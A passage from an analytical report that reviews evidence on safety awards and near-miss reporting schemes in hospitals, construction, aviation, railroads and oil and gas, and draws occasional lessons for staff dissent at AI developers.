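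Safety climate concerns what management wants when safety gets in the way, which is close to the belief that an award for speaking up would need to change. In a focus group, one worker said that being careful about other trades' safety at first "looks like you're a jerk but now everyone sees the reason why". Achiam's colleagues were trying to achieve roughly that change with the jackass trophy. This is only one worker's account, though, and the researchers did not measure how often workers reported hazards or raised objections.

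The trial also can't separate the effect of the lunch from that of the information workers received. By the end, 76% of workers at the B-SAFE sites knew how their subcontractor's score compared with others, against 24% elsewhere, and they were more likely to have received feedback on safety. The feedback may have accounted for most of the effect. The lunch created some peer pressure, since another worker said that no subcontractor wanted to "mess up and cost the other guys". Because a safety manager counted the hazards, the best way to respond to that pressure was to fix them. If the lunch had depended on how few problems the workers themselves reported, the same pressure would have encouraged silence.

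### The experiment behind a claim about nurses

Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, interviewed 15 nurses at an Indonesian hospital that had recorded no incident reports for three years. Several nurses complained that there was no reward for reporting. Others feared blame or a transfer to another unit, and some said management had never responded to their reports. Pramesona and colleagues cite a randomised experiment as having found that incentives affect motivation for safety reporting only for a short time.

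In the experiment they cite, *How Effectively Safety Incentives Work?*, Ahmed and Faheem (2021) gave safety incentives to 45 of 89 workers at three small and medium-sized manufacturers in Pakistan. The other 44 were similar in age, experience and other characteristics. Workers rated their own safety motivation and safety performance in a questionnaire. The experiment did not measure reporting, and the researchers mention speaking up about safety only as a possible topic for future research.

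| Average rating | Before | Just after | One month later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety performance, with incentives | 4.01 | 4.65 | 4.73 | 4.20 |
| Safety motivation, with incentives | 4.05 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 4.17 |

After three months, the group without incentives had ratings of 4.23 for performance and 4.18 for motivation, so the advantage had disappeared.

This is weak evidence even about safety in general. Ahmed and Faheem call the experiment randomised, but they describe only matching workers into similar groups, with no random draw. They also do not say what the incentive was, so the nursing paper's remark about salary increases has no basis. The three firms had 19, 28 and 42 employees, which cannot be combined to make groups of 45 and 44, so at least one firm must have had workers in both groups. Workers who knew they had received an incentive, and perhaps that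 a colleague had not, may simply have rated themselves higher for a while. The fading is plausible and worth watching for in any award scheme, but the study can't show whether incentives increase reporting, even briefly.

### How far these settings are from dissent

In most of these experiments, the people in charge already wanted more of what they were rewarding. The organisation wanted a better database, the schools wanted full classrooms, and no contractor was defending the use of an unsafe ladder. The expected loss from retaliation was close to zero, so an award had to overcome only boredom or inconvenience. A 12% improvement in students' work on a database is therefore no basis for estimating how many more engineers would object to a launch.

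In the whistleblowing game, a report does hurt the manager, but everyone knew that reporting would cost the employee exactly $2.50. The game therefore couldn't test an award's main potential benefit, which is to change what staff believe about the risk. The Afghan experiment did involve real fear, but employees were reporting on colleagues to a ministry that wanted the information, rather than objecting to a decision the ministry had made.

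A direct test would need a leader committed to a plan, employees who think it is a mistake, and a real risk in telling the leader so. Researchers can't ethically put randomly chosen people's careers in danger. They could instead find a company where a leader had honoured someone for opposing one of the leader's own decisions, tell a random half of the staff in other offices about it, and count who objects to later decisions. Even this would be difficult, because detecting a rise in objectors from 10% to 15% of staff would again take nearly 700 people in each half, and the staff who were told might tell the others.

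## Hospital good-catch awards

Hospital staff see many more near misses than they report, and hospitals use good-catch awards to try to narrow the gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at one large hospital in Sichuan, China, for *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. In the previous 12 months, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, most commonly a mismatched count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 478 of the 1,551 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

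The share of near misses that reached the reporting system was probably lower still, because a nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as a reporter. The nurses answered in ranges such as "2–5", so the exact share is unknown. They reported at most 37% of the near misses they saw, assuming each nurse saw the fewest and reported the most that her answers allow. Taking the middle of each range gives about 19%.

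When asked what stopped them, 63% of the nurses agreed that they feared blame, 57% that they lacked time and 56% that they feared damaging working relationships. Only 23% said they received feedback after a report. Nurses who thought the reporting system was easy to use and worth using were much more likely to have reported something. After Li and colleagues adjusted for these views and for the barriers, nurses who felt more comfortable speaking up were no more likely to have filed a report. These measures overlap, and a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. Still, filing a form seems to be a different act from challenging a surgeon, which only 33% of the nurses felt comfortable doing.

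Underreporting is common elsewhere too. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, cite estimates that staff report 22–39% of errors in the United Kingdom and 40–50% in the United States, though other estimates are as low as 1–3%. In the 16 studies they reviewed, some nurses regarded near misses as a routine part of the job and saw no need to report them. An award could plausibly change that belief by showing staff that somebody wants to hear about near misses, but it won't make a slow reporting form faster to fill in.

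### How a programme works

Wallace, Mamrol and Finley (2017), in *Promote a Culture of Safety with Good Catch Reports*, interviewed managers at five Pennsylvania hospitals about their programmes. Staff can usually submit a good catch by email, by phone, on paper or through the hospital's ordinary reporting system, and some hospitals accept anonymous submissions. Each month the hospital draws winners at random or has a committee score the entries. Winners get a thank-you note and perhaps a pin, a gift card, a meal voucher or some paid time off. Someone should then look for the cause of the hazard, fix it and tell staff what changed. At one hospital, one person reviewed nominations in about an hour a week, while others convened a committee.

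Some hospitals present these awards with more ceremony. At UPMC Hamot, four employees each quarter receive a plaque named after Josie King, a girl who died after a medical mistake. The chief executive or chief operating officer, the chief nurse and the chief medical officer visit the winner's department during the winner's shift and read the story to colleagues there.

Deciding who deserves an award can be awkward. *Development of a Safety Awards Program* reports that after the Veterans Affairs Connecticut Healthcare System began inviting nominations in 2020, they rose from about one every two months to three a month. Many were for things that were just part of the nominee's job, and at first the organisers thanked people and turned these down. After a few weeks they worried that this would put people off, so they created three levels of award.

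The top level is for staff who go beyond their duties, and it comes with a certificate, a stress ball, a stick of bubble gum and a baseball card bearing the winner's picture. The middle level is for staff who stop work over a safety concern within their own job and then help to improve the process. Staff who deal with a concern as part of their normal duties get a thank-you email, copied to their supervisor. The email is a sensible answer to the worry that awards make ordinary reporting look heroic, because it acknowledges the work without treating it as exceptional.

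The hospital gave 59 awards in the first 18 months, compared with 14 in the previous two years. That is nearly six times as many per month, but the organisers control the number of awards, and more than half of the 59 were at the two new levels. The hospital gave top-level awards about two and a half times as often as it had given awards before. Reports of both near misses and actual harm also rose, and in annual surveys somewhat more staff said they felt safe and did not fear reprisal. The awards were only one part of a wider safety drive that began the same year, and the article calls for a formal evaluation.

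### Programmes that greatly increased reports

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center introduced an anonymous reporting system for near misses in 2003, but few employees used it. *26,000 Close Call Reports*, by Simmons, Mick and colleagues, describes how the hospital began turning reporting into a baseball league in December 2005. Nursing units became teams, with names such as the Hazard Hunters. Every report earned the team a point, and the team with the most reports in its division won a pizza party. The vice president of nursing served as league commissioner and visited the units to hand out pins.

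Reporters stayed anonymous in the scoring because the form recorded a unit code and no name. Each report had a tracking number that the reporter could use to look up what the hospital had done about it. Many awards reveal who spoke up, and a team prize is one way to avoid this.

By July 2007 staff had filed 25,921 reports, or about 1,300 a month. According to Becker's ASC's *Patient safety tool guide to increasing reporting of potential medical errors*, reports rose by 1,468% in the six-month pilot, to nearly 16 times the previous level. But the hospital had also put a reporting icon on every computer desktop two months before the pilot, and the programme included training, weekly scoreboards and a new end-of-shift safety report. Reports jumped whenever a new season began. The contest may have contributed, but the number of people taking part was also growing, because a new group of four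 or five units joined every six months.

A league that gives one point per report clearly gives staff a reason to pad the count. Simmons and colleagues don't estimate how many reports were trivial, but they mention that many confirmed that existing safeguards, such as routine chart checks, were catching errors. Such reports are reassuring but don't reveal a new hazard. Some staff also asked why units that fixed problems without reporting them got no reward. The organisers replied that the hospital can't deal with the cause of a problem it never hears about. They were right, but so were the staff, because the league rewarded units for reporting problems and not for fixing them.

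The other large increases come with even less detail. Wallace and colleagues cite a conference poster reporting a 240% rise in good catches after a "Great Catch" programme began in a pediatric unit at Penn State's medical center in Hershey. They don't say how many reports there were before, and a rise from 5 to 17 would be 240%. Staff on the unit found that nursing leaders acted on their reports immediately, which may have encouraged them more than the recognition did. The manager who set up UPMC Hamot's programme estimated the increase there at about 30%.

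American Data Network's *Good Catch Initiative* describes a 2017 campaign at 45 Arkansas hospitals in which near-miss reports rose 47% above their earlier level. The company puts the increase at 246 reports a month, which implies a rise from about 12 to 17 at the average hospital. It organised the campaign, sells data services to hospitals and published the results itself, so it had reason to present them favourably. But it played down the prizes, concluding that "consistent communication is the greater motivator".

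The company also followed up with the hospitals about six months after the campaign, which few organisers of such schemes seem to do. American Data Network's *Good Catch Campaign’s Compelling Results After 6 Months* reports that 19 of the 45 hospitals (42%) replied, and 8 of those 19 (42%) said near-miss reports had fallen since the campaign ended. Hospitals that had lost interest were probably less likely to reply, so the true proportion with fewer reports may be higher. The company doesn't say which hospitals had stopped giving prizes, so the drop might reflect the end of the publicity, the end of the prizes or safer care.

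### When the mix of reports changes

More recently, the radiation oncology department at the Medical College of Wisconsin introduced an incentive for reporting safety events in January 2025, and average monthly reports rose from 8.49 to 18.86. Chen, Prah and Paulson (2026), in *Routine physics work efficacy and efficiency improvement*, mainly studied a new way of sharing work between physicists that began in October 2023. They compared the 21 months before and after it started, and warned that the incentive might have changed how much staff reported without any change in how often things went wrong.

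They also classified the reports related to dosimetry, the planning of radiation doses. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of dosimetry report | 21 months before | 21 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Operations or process improvement | 29 | 46 |
| Near miss | 13 | 15 |
| Unsafe condition | 7 | 4 |
| Radiation incident or other safety incident | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 69 |

The total rose by 30%, but near misses and unsafe conditions together fell from 20 to 19. All of the growth was in reports about how the department could run better, which may still be useful. A manager looking only at the total would have assumed that staff were disclosing more dangers. The numbers are small, and the incentive covered only about the last six months of the second period, so it may not have caused the shift.

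Recognition may also have changed the mix of cases discussed at a radiology department in Leeds, England. Organisers of its regular meetings to review errors began inviting "good spots" too, in which someone had noticed an easily missed finding. The person responsible was named at the meeting and given a bottle of craft beer or a similar token. According to *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?*, good spots became more common over five years while the total number of cases stayed about the same, so they were replacing errors. Good spots often taught the same lessons as errors, but the radiologists responded to them very differently. Still, a department that hears more about its successes and less about its mistakes could be losing information even as its meetings feel better.

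### Programmes that fixed the hazards

*Patient safety reporting systems* (Herzer, Mirrer and colleagues, 2012) describes a six-phase process that staff used to deal with hazards in a suite of 16 operating rooms at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Someone identifies a hazard and reports it, and a team from several professions analyses the cause and reduces the danger. The person or group who reported it then gets a Good Catch award, and the team later checks whether the improvement has lasted.

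The suite gave awards for 29 hazards from 2008 onwards. Each led to an improvement, and 25 of the improvements (86%) lasted. In one case, an anesthesiologist found a vial of highly concentrated heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, in a bin for the weaker version. The team removed it, investigated how it got there, set up a process to keep the concentrated version out of the hospital's stock, and monitored the result for more than a year.

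The record of 29 improvements for 29 hazards is less impressive than it looks, because the award comes after the mitigation, and a hazard that nobody dealt with might never have reached the award phase. Judging the whole process would require knowing how many reported hazards led to no improvement. But giving the award after the mitigation is a good idea, because anyone who sees a colleague receive it also learns that the hospital acted on the report. The award should therefore raise both quantities on the left side of the earlier decision rule: the chance of changing something and the value of being thanked.

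The radiation oncology department at the University of North Carolina also acted on staff reports. Staff reported 560 good catches, and the department started 31 formal improvement projects, 26 of which lasted. According to Wallace and colleagues, more than half of the good catches involved problems like poor communication or people not following standard procedures. Staff survey results on safety culture improved over the same period.

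Those surveys are hard to interpret. *Implementation of an Event Reporting and Learning System*, by Mazur, Fenton-Wilhelm and Amos, reports that the number of respondents rose from 20 in 2009 to 81 in 2015, in a department of about 110, so the later results include many people who had not answered the early surveys. The department also used an unusually broad definition of a good catch that included events that had caused harm, delay or waste, so its count can't be compared with counts from hospitals that include only near misses and unsafe conditions.

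Rewards were a small part of what the department did. Mazur and colleagues list them alongside support from the department's chair, feedback, time set aside for improvement work and dedicated coaches. Their slides also show a daily morning conference where clinicians question each other's treatment plans. Questioning a colleague's plan in front of others is closer to dissent than filing a report, and this practice could have improved the survey results even without awards.

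### The Pennsylvania figures

Wallace and colleagues also used Pennsylvania's reporting system to compare the number of good catches reported by hospitals across the state with the number of "serious events", in which a patient was harmed.

| | 2005 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good catches | 33,777 | 54,472 | +61% |
| Serious events | 6,008 | 5,269 | −12% |
| Good catches per serious event | 5.6 | 10.3 | +84% |

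This is what one would hope to see if awards led to more reports and the reports led to safer care. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the increase in good catches. If serious events had stayed at 6,008, the ratio would still have reached 9.1. But Wallace and colleagues did not separate hospitals with awards from those without, so the figures can't show that awards contributed.

Awards also probably don't explain the whole increase. The programmes at the five hospitals interviewed started between January 2012 and October 2016, so none existed for the first seven years of the period. Even if every hospital in the state had started a programme and matched UPMC Hamot's 30% increase, that would account for only about half of the 61% increase. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as easier software, more patients or more pressure from regulators.

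A few hospitals may also have had a large effect on the total. Wallace and colleagues give the 2016 ratio for each hospital type that has at least ten members, and the highest is 9.03, below the statewide 10.3. For the figures to be consistent, the six remaining hospitals must have raised the average by supplying at least 6,900 of the good catches, or about an eighth of the state's total. So the statewide ratio is a poor guide to a typical hospital.

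A hospital can also have a high ratio of good catches to serious events while reporting only a narrow range of problems. One Pennsylvania hospital had three times as many good catches per serious event as similar hospitals, but 98% of them were about medication. Its reporting of other problems, such as laboratory errors, was well below that of similar hospitals. Its staff may have learned that medication was the subject people reported.

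Randomly choosing which hospitals start a programme would avoid many of these problems. Nobody appears to have done this for good-catch awards, but French researchers did it for a reporting programme without awards, in *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate*. They assigned 17 primary care centres to online training, a risk adviser and meetings to analyse incidents, and compared them with 18 others. The reporting rate was 2.7 times as high with the programme, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 11.0, so the programme may have had no effect. Only seven of the 17 centres carried out all of it. Since a difference that large could be due to chance in a trial with 35 centres, a 47% rise with no comparison group is weak evidence.

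### What did the work?

Most programmes introduce training, publicity, feedback and prizes together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. Vijayan and Limon (2022) introduced them one at a time in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, a study at a California children's hospital with 39 positions for residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty). Together, the residents had been filing fewer than one safety report a month.

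The first step was a series of lectures on what to report and how. Hospital leaders then added residents' reports to the measures the chief executive presented to the board each month. In the third step, a senior doctor thanked each resident who filed a report and explained what the hospital had done about it. Finally, residents could propose a solution along with their report, and the best proposal won $10.

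| Step | Length | Average reports a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | | 0.6 | |
| Education | 6 months | 5.8 | +5.2 |
| Leaders' involvement | 11 months | 8.8 | +3.0 |
| Feedback | 8 months | 12.3 | +3.5 |
| $10 prize | 5 months | 16.6 | +4.3 |

Vijayan and Limon attribute the largest increase in reports to feedback and say they saw no further rise after offering money. Their averages seem to conflict with this, because the increases were larger at the education and prize steps than at the feedback step. Perhaps reports kept climbing during the feedback step and had levelled off by the time the prize began. They found no statistically significant difference between the steps.

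Steady growth fits the figures about as well. Plotted at the middle of each step, the first three averages lie almost exactly on a straight line that rises by 0.36 reports a month. Extending the line to the prize step gives an average of 14.7, and over only five months chance could easily raise that to the observed 16.6. Reports may have increased simply because residents saw other residents reporting.

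Every resident went through the steps in the same order, so later steps also benefited from earlier ones. Feedback, for example, might have done little for residents who had never learned to use the form. The feedback step also began in March 2020, when COVID-19 was starting to disrupt hospitals. Throughout the study, residents had a target of four reports each a year, or 13 a month for the whole group. Once the board was watching that number, senior doctors had a reason to push for reports even without the $10 prize.

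The study is even weaker evidence about awards, because the $10 rewarded the best solution, not reporting. The increase did last for at least six months after the study ended, longer than most programmes have shown.

Feedback is still a good candidate explanation for the results. The Chinese nurses lacked it more often than anything else, and American Data Network came to a similar view about communication after its campaign. This explanation also fits Fiorin's finding that Afghan education employees were more willing to report when they thought the ministry might act. None of this evidence is strong, but it comes from quite different settings.

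A little evidence also suggests that symbolic rewards matter less than cash. *Hospital Climate and Peer Report Intention on Adverse Medical Events* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 503 health professionals at 43 Chinese hospitals about reporting incidents that harmed a patient. Those who expected a cash reward for reporting a colleague's incident were more willing to do so. Expecting appreciation or a better chance of promotion had no clear link to willingness to report. But the survey measured only intentions, and Fiorin's field experiment found that cash made people less willing to report colleagues who might be punished.

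### How the programmes do on the five tests

The table applies the first four tests from the start of the report. It leaves out the fifth, whether people who spoke up fared worse afterwards than similar colleagues, because no programme published data on it.

| Programme | More reports for the same exposure? | More serious or new concerns? | More people, including juniors? | Did decisions change? |
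|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.D. Anderson | Far more reports, exposure unknown | Unknown; many showed that safeguards worked | More units, but individuals were anonymous | Yes, several projects |
| Penn State Hershey | 240% more, exposure unknown | Unknown | Reporting also rose in other units | Yes, according to staff |
| Arkansas | 47% more, exposure unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, at some hospitals |
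| Veterans Affairs Connecticut | More reports, exposure unknown | Some serious cases, no comparison | Winners included junior and nonclinical staff | Yes, in some cases |
| Wisconsin | 51% more over 21 months, with similar workload | No sign of it in dosimetry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Johns Hopkins | Unknown | Some serious cases, no comparison | Unknown | Yes, 25 lasting improvements |
| North Carolina | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, 26 lasting projects |
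| California residents | Far more reports, exposure unknown | Unknown | Yes, all were junior doctors | Yes, in some cases |

The programmes are most successful at changing decisions. One Arkansas hospital, for example, began requiring a clotting test before any patient received the blood thinner Coumadin. But once hospitals knew about a problem, such as concentrated heparin in the wrong bin, they generally wanted to fix it.

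The lack of evidence on the fifth test matters more for dissent than for hazard reports. Hospitals could gather that evidence fairly easily, since they already know who won and keep everyone's pay and promotion records. The Connecticut surveys usefully measured whether staff feared reprisal, but staff can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A few winners did come close to dissent. American Nurse describes a scrub nurse who won a fleece jacket for halting the start of an operation because nobody had carried out the "time out", a required pause for a final check. She was interrupting people who were ready to begin, probably including a surgeon with much more status. But while the surgeon might have been annoyed, he or she could hardly have defended skipping a required check. An engineer who objects to a launch date has no such protection unless the company has already written down what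 must happen before a launch.

One of the top-level winners in Connecticut was a sitter, an employee who stays with patients to keep them safe. At the change of shift she heard that her patient was asleep and hadn't moved for a while. She found him cold, couldn't wake him and insisted to a nurse that "something was wrong". The patient went straight to intensive care. It takes some courage for a junior employee to contradict what she has just heard, but the nurse had no reason to want her to be wrong.

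### Are more reports useful anyway?

Defenders of good-catch awards can reply that a hospital can benefit from more reports without knowing why they increased. Wallace and colleagues describe a patient care assistant who was moving a patient into a bed when it rolled, even though its wheels were locked. She raised the problem at her unit's daily safety meeting. Staff checked the other beds and found that 60% needed wheel-lock repairs, and the hospital then inspected beds everywhere. The repairs would have been just as valuable if she had spoken up only to win a prize.

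This argument is good up to a point. Awards cost little, a single report can prevent a death, and a hospital that waited for a randomised trial would miss hazards in the meantime. Defenders can add that a working programme should increase reports at first. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments*, a review of ways to protect tired nurses, warns that hospitals may abandon good programmes because they mistake better reporting for worse safety. It advises hospitals to expect an early increase and to treat it as a sign of better detection.

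But hospital leaders can't tell from simple counts of reports whether reporting has improved or care has worsened, as As'ad complains in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (2026). The review on tired nurses therefore also recommends tracking safety measures that don't depend on staff reports. Without them, a hospital can still fix each hazard it hears about, but it can't claim that its staff have become more candid.

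Extra reports also take time to read. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* describes a health centre that used an engineering method to improve its reporting. Teaching staff there to recognise incidents brought in many nonessential reports, which burdened the system. At M.D. Anderson's rate of 1,300 reports a month, spending 15 minutes on each would take two people working full time. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations could respond equally to every report at that volume. If important reports get lost among the rest, staff will conclude that reporting is futile. A hospital with that problem should probably hire a reviewer before giving out more award pins.

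The defence also depends on somebody wanting to fix the problem. A hospital can repair a wheel lock regardless of why someone reported it, but 50 more objections to a launch would do little to help an AI developer if its chief executive had already decided to ignore them.

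## Near-miss reporting schemes in aviation and industry

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, is one of the world's largest near-miss schemes. People who work in US aviation send it more than 100,000 reports a year. They receive no payments or gifts for reporting, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025. But they get some protection from punishment, and NASA promises to keep their names secret.

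### How the aviation system works

The system began after a crash that wider sharing of an earlier near miss might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

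The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that the programme would work much better if someone else received the reports, since the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA has done this since April 1976, and the FAA provides the money. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

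1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else fills in a form, usually online. One part of it, the ID strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.
3. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the name still on it. Reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, also with names.
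4. For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the ID strip with the time, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts delete everything else that could identify the reporter or anyone mentioned, and destroy the original.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It can't order a repair, but organisations often respond. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. NASA also publishes research and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with excerpts from reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

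The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives any fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
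- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

For someone who has made a mistake, the waiver can be worth much more than a plaque. Suppose a pilot has strayed from her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend her, which would cost her $20,000. By spending half an hour on a report, she removes an expected loss of $1,000, five times the value of the $200 plaque in the earlier example. A pilot who notices a confusing sign but has broken no rule gains nothing from the waiver. Immunity should therefore mainly attract reports from people who have broken a rule.

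### What the number of reports shows

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month when the system began. The monthly average rose to about 11,000 by the first half of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). In April 2026 NASA said it had received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and generally received over 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February. Some pilots worried about cuts when NASA asked for public comments on the system in 2025, but Wiles quoted an assurance that the review was routine in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA received 640 comments, which it described as overwhelmingly supportive, and has no planned end date for the system.

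Most of these reports are filed internally by airline staff and then forwarded by the airline. NASA's 2025 filing gave a high estimate of 126,000 reports a year, of which 107,100 (85%) would come from airlines. Many of these come from Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which an airline, the FAA and usually a union agree to handle safety problems through what the FAA calls corrective action instead of discipline. Many staff are therefore willing to tell their employer, at least when it has agreed in advance not to punish them, so the system's size doesn't show that they will confide only in an outsider.

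The number of reports also can't show what share of near misses people report. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded flights and not because pilots had become more afraid to report. NASA warns that the several thousand reports it gets each year about altitude deviations could cover more than half of all such deviations or only a small fraction.

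The FAA also has not tested what would happen without immunity. NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data" if reporters lose their protections. This prediction is probably right, but NASA made it while asking for permission to continue the programme.

### The railroad trials

American railroads offered a harder test because they had long punished mistakes. Under a 1908 law, an injured railroad worker's compensation depends on how much of the injury was the employer's fault, which gives each side a financial reason to blame the other. The Federal Railroad Administration borrowed the aviation model for its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), where "close call" means a near miss. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four sites for five years each. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific ran the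 freight sites, and Amtrak and New Jersey Transit ran the passenger sites.

Employees sent reports to an outside body, either NASA or the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which removed the names. A team of union representatives, managers and federal inspectors then looked for causes and sent recommendations to more senior managers. When a mistake was impossible to hide, such as damaging a switch by driving a train through it when it was set the wrong way, the employee also told the railroad, which waived discipline. At the three sites with data, 44% of reports were about events like this, and the railroads would not otherwise have known about the other 56%.

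Ranney and colleagues kept the sites' identities secret and numbered them.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 employees | Change in derailments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 at first, 0.87 later | −41% |
| 2 | 0.75 at first, 0.45 later | −30% when staff were using the system heavily |
| 3 | 0.57 at first, 0.80 later | −20% |
| 4 | 3.10 throughout | No significant improvement |

Site 4 had by far the most reports and the worst results, so comparing the four sites by report counts alone would have been misleading. Its workers distrusted management and treated a report as a "get out of jail free" card, giving too little detail for anyone to find the cause. Management brought in a harsher discipline system during the trial, and one employee lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. By the final survey, workers there were less willing to report, yet the number of reports had hardly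 changed.

The falls in derailments at the other three sites are encouraging, but the programme may not have caused all of the improvement. Ranney and colleagues did not assign sites at random, and Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison location. At Site 1, another large safety programme began around the time reporting slowed. The evaluators also allowed comparisons before and after a date when staff thought safety had begun to improve, which makes an improvement more likely to appear. Site 2 does provide some evidence that the programme helped, because derailments caused by damaged switches returned to their old rate during periods when workers stopped reporting such damage.

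Two sites also held fewer discipline hearings, partly because the programme waives discipline for some offences. At all four sites, workers thought relations with their supervisors over safety had improved.

Both freight railroads left after the trial, even though it had gone well at one of them, where the parties couldn't agree on how to continue. The programme grew among passenger railroads, but the later evidence on safety is weaker. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than other railroads in only some cases. Reports fell by 64% in 2020 and by May 2024 had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railroads had joined. The programme is also expensive for its size. NASA puts the contract cost at about $3 million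 a year for each of its two systems, which comes to roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per railroad report.

The US government remains interested in such schemes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a new trial at a Class I railroad, the largest size category, though the evaluation aimed to improve the trial and not to measure accidents. The US military has separate systems for problems such as bird strikes, cranes and parachute drops. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the Defense Department could improve its near-miss reporting, consulting six experts on these military systems and 13 from civilian industries such as health care, retail and construction.

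### Prizes for injury-free months

Many industrial employers give safety prizes, but often for having no reported injuries. Suppose a crew of 50 will get $100 each if nobody is injured this month, and on the 29th a worker cuts his hand on a sharp edge. Reporting the cut would cost him $100 and his colleagues $4,900 between them. If it isn't serious, he will probably bandage it himself and not report it. Management would then count the month as injury-free and leave the sharp edge in place.

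Houette and Mueller-Hirth (2022) write in *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries* that financial rewards for low injury rates have led to underreporting in dangerous industries. They also cite an argument that bonuses for reducing hazards to individual workers at BP's Texas City refinery, the site of a disaster in 2005, may have distracted people from the danger of a major accident. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by rewarding teams for a quarter without safety incidents.

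The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has changed its position on prizes for low injury rates. In 2016 it issued a rule against retaliation for injury reports and warned that withholding a prize from a worker who reported an injury could break the rule. In October 2018 it said that employers could offer these prizes if they took adequate precautions to make sure workers felt free to report. OSHA said a promise not to retaliate might not be enough when a worker stood to lose a substantial reward, and suggested precautions such as also rewarding people for identifying unsafe conditions.

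OSHA has been consistently more favorable to rewards for reporting hazards. NASP's *Reporting near misses* describes a fact sheet in which OSHA and the National Safety Council say these rewards can encourage people to report. They at least reverse the incentive, because the worker with the cut hand would now gain by mentioning the sharp edge. But the article also quotes a warning that workers who have met a reporting quota may ignore the next near miss, even if it is more dangerous.

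### What oil and gas workers wanted

In 2018, Houette and Mueller-Hirth visited eight sites in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico run by one oil and gas services company, and interviewed 41 people, from painters and deck crew to managers. The company based its safety rewards on cards that employees filled in when they noticed a hazard or an example of safe or unsafe behaviour. One Malaysian vessel with about 60 workers aimed for 200 cards a month. A nearby platform with about 50 workers had the same target, but replaced it with individual targets because people were copying each other's cards.

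Almost all the managers and supervisors thought the cards got people involved in safety. Other employees said they filled them in to win a reward or because the cards counted towards their performance targets. Safety staff complained about duplicate cards and cards reporting that someone had wiped up spilled water. At one head office in a modern tower block, about 250 employees each had to report something every quarter. Houette and Mueller-Hirth suggest that the hazards they could report included steam from the kettle and old food in the fridge.

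Employees often heard nothing after handing in a card. One site replaced the cards with an app that let people see what happened to their reports. Staff generally considered the app an improvement, and it reduced the number of reports people made just for the sake of it.

Workers valued symbolic awards. They liked certificates, and several wanted them because migrant workers on temporary contracts could show one to their next employer. Most preferred large ceremonies with senior managers present, and those who had won something said they felt more proud than embarrassed. Everyone outside management wanted the company to recognise teams more than individuals, because safety depended on the whole crew. Only one of the eight sites did so, giving a hamper of snacks each month to the team that submitted the most cards.

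Some workers cared more about whether the company looked after them. One maintenance worker said that broken tiles in the living quarters' toilets had gone unrepaired even though the safety officer kept raising the problem with head office. Prizes for noticing hazards probably seem rather hollow to workers when known hazards aren't fixed.

A company employee was present at every site, which may have made people less critical, and some interviews used a company translator. The interviews also show only what workers said they liked, not whether any award led to better reports.

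### The champagne and the lost tool

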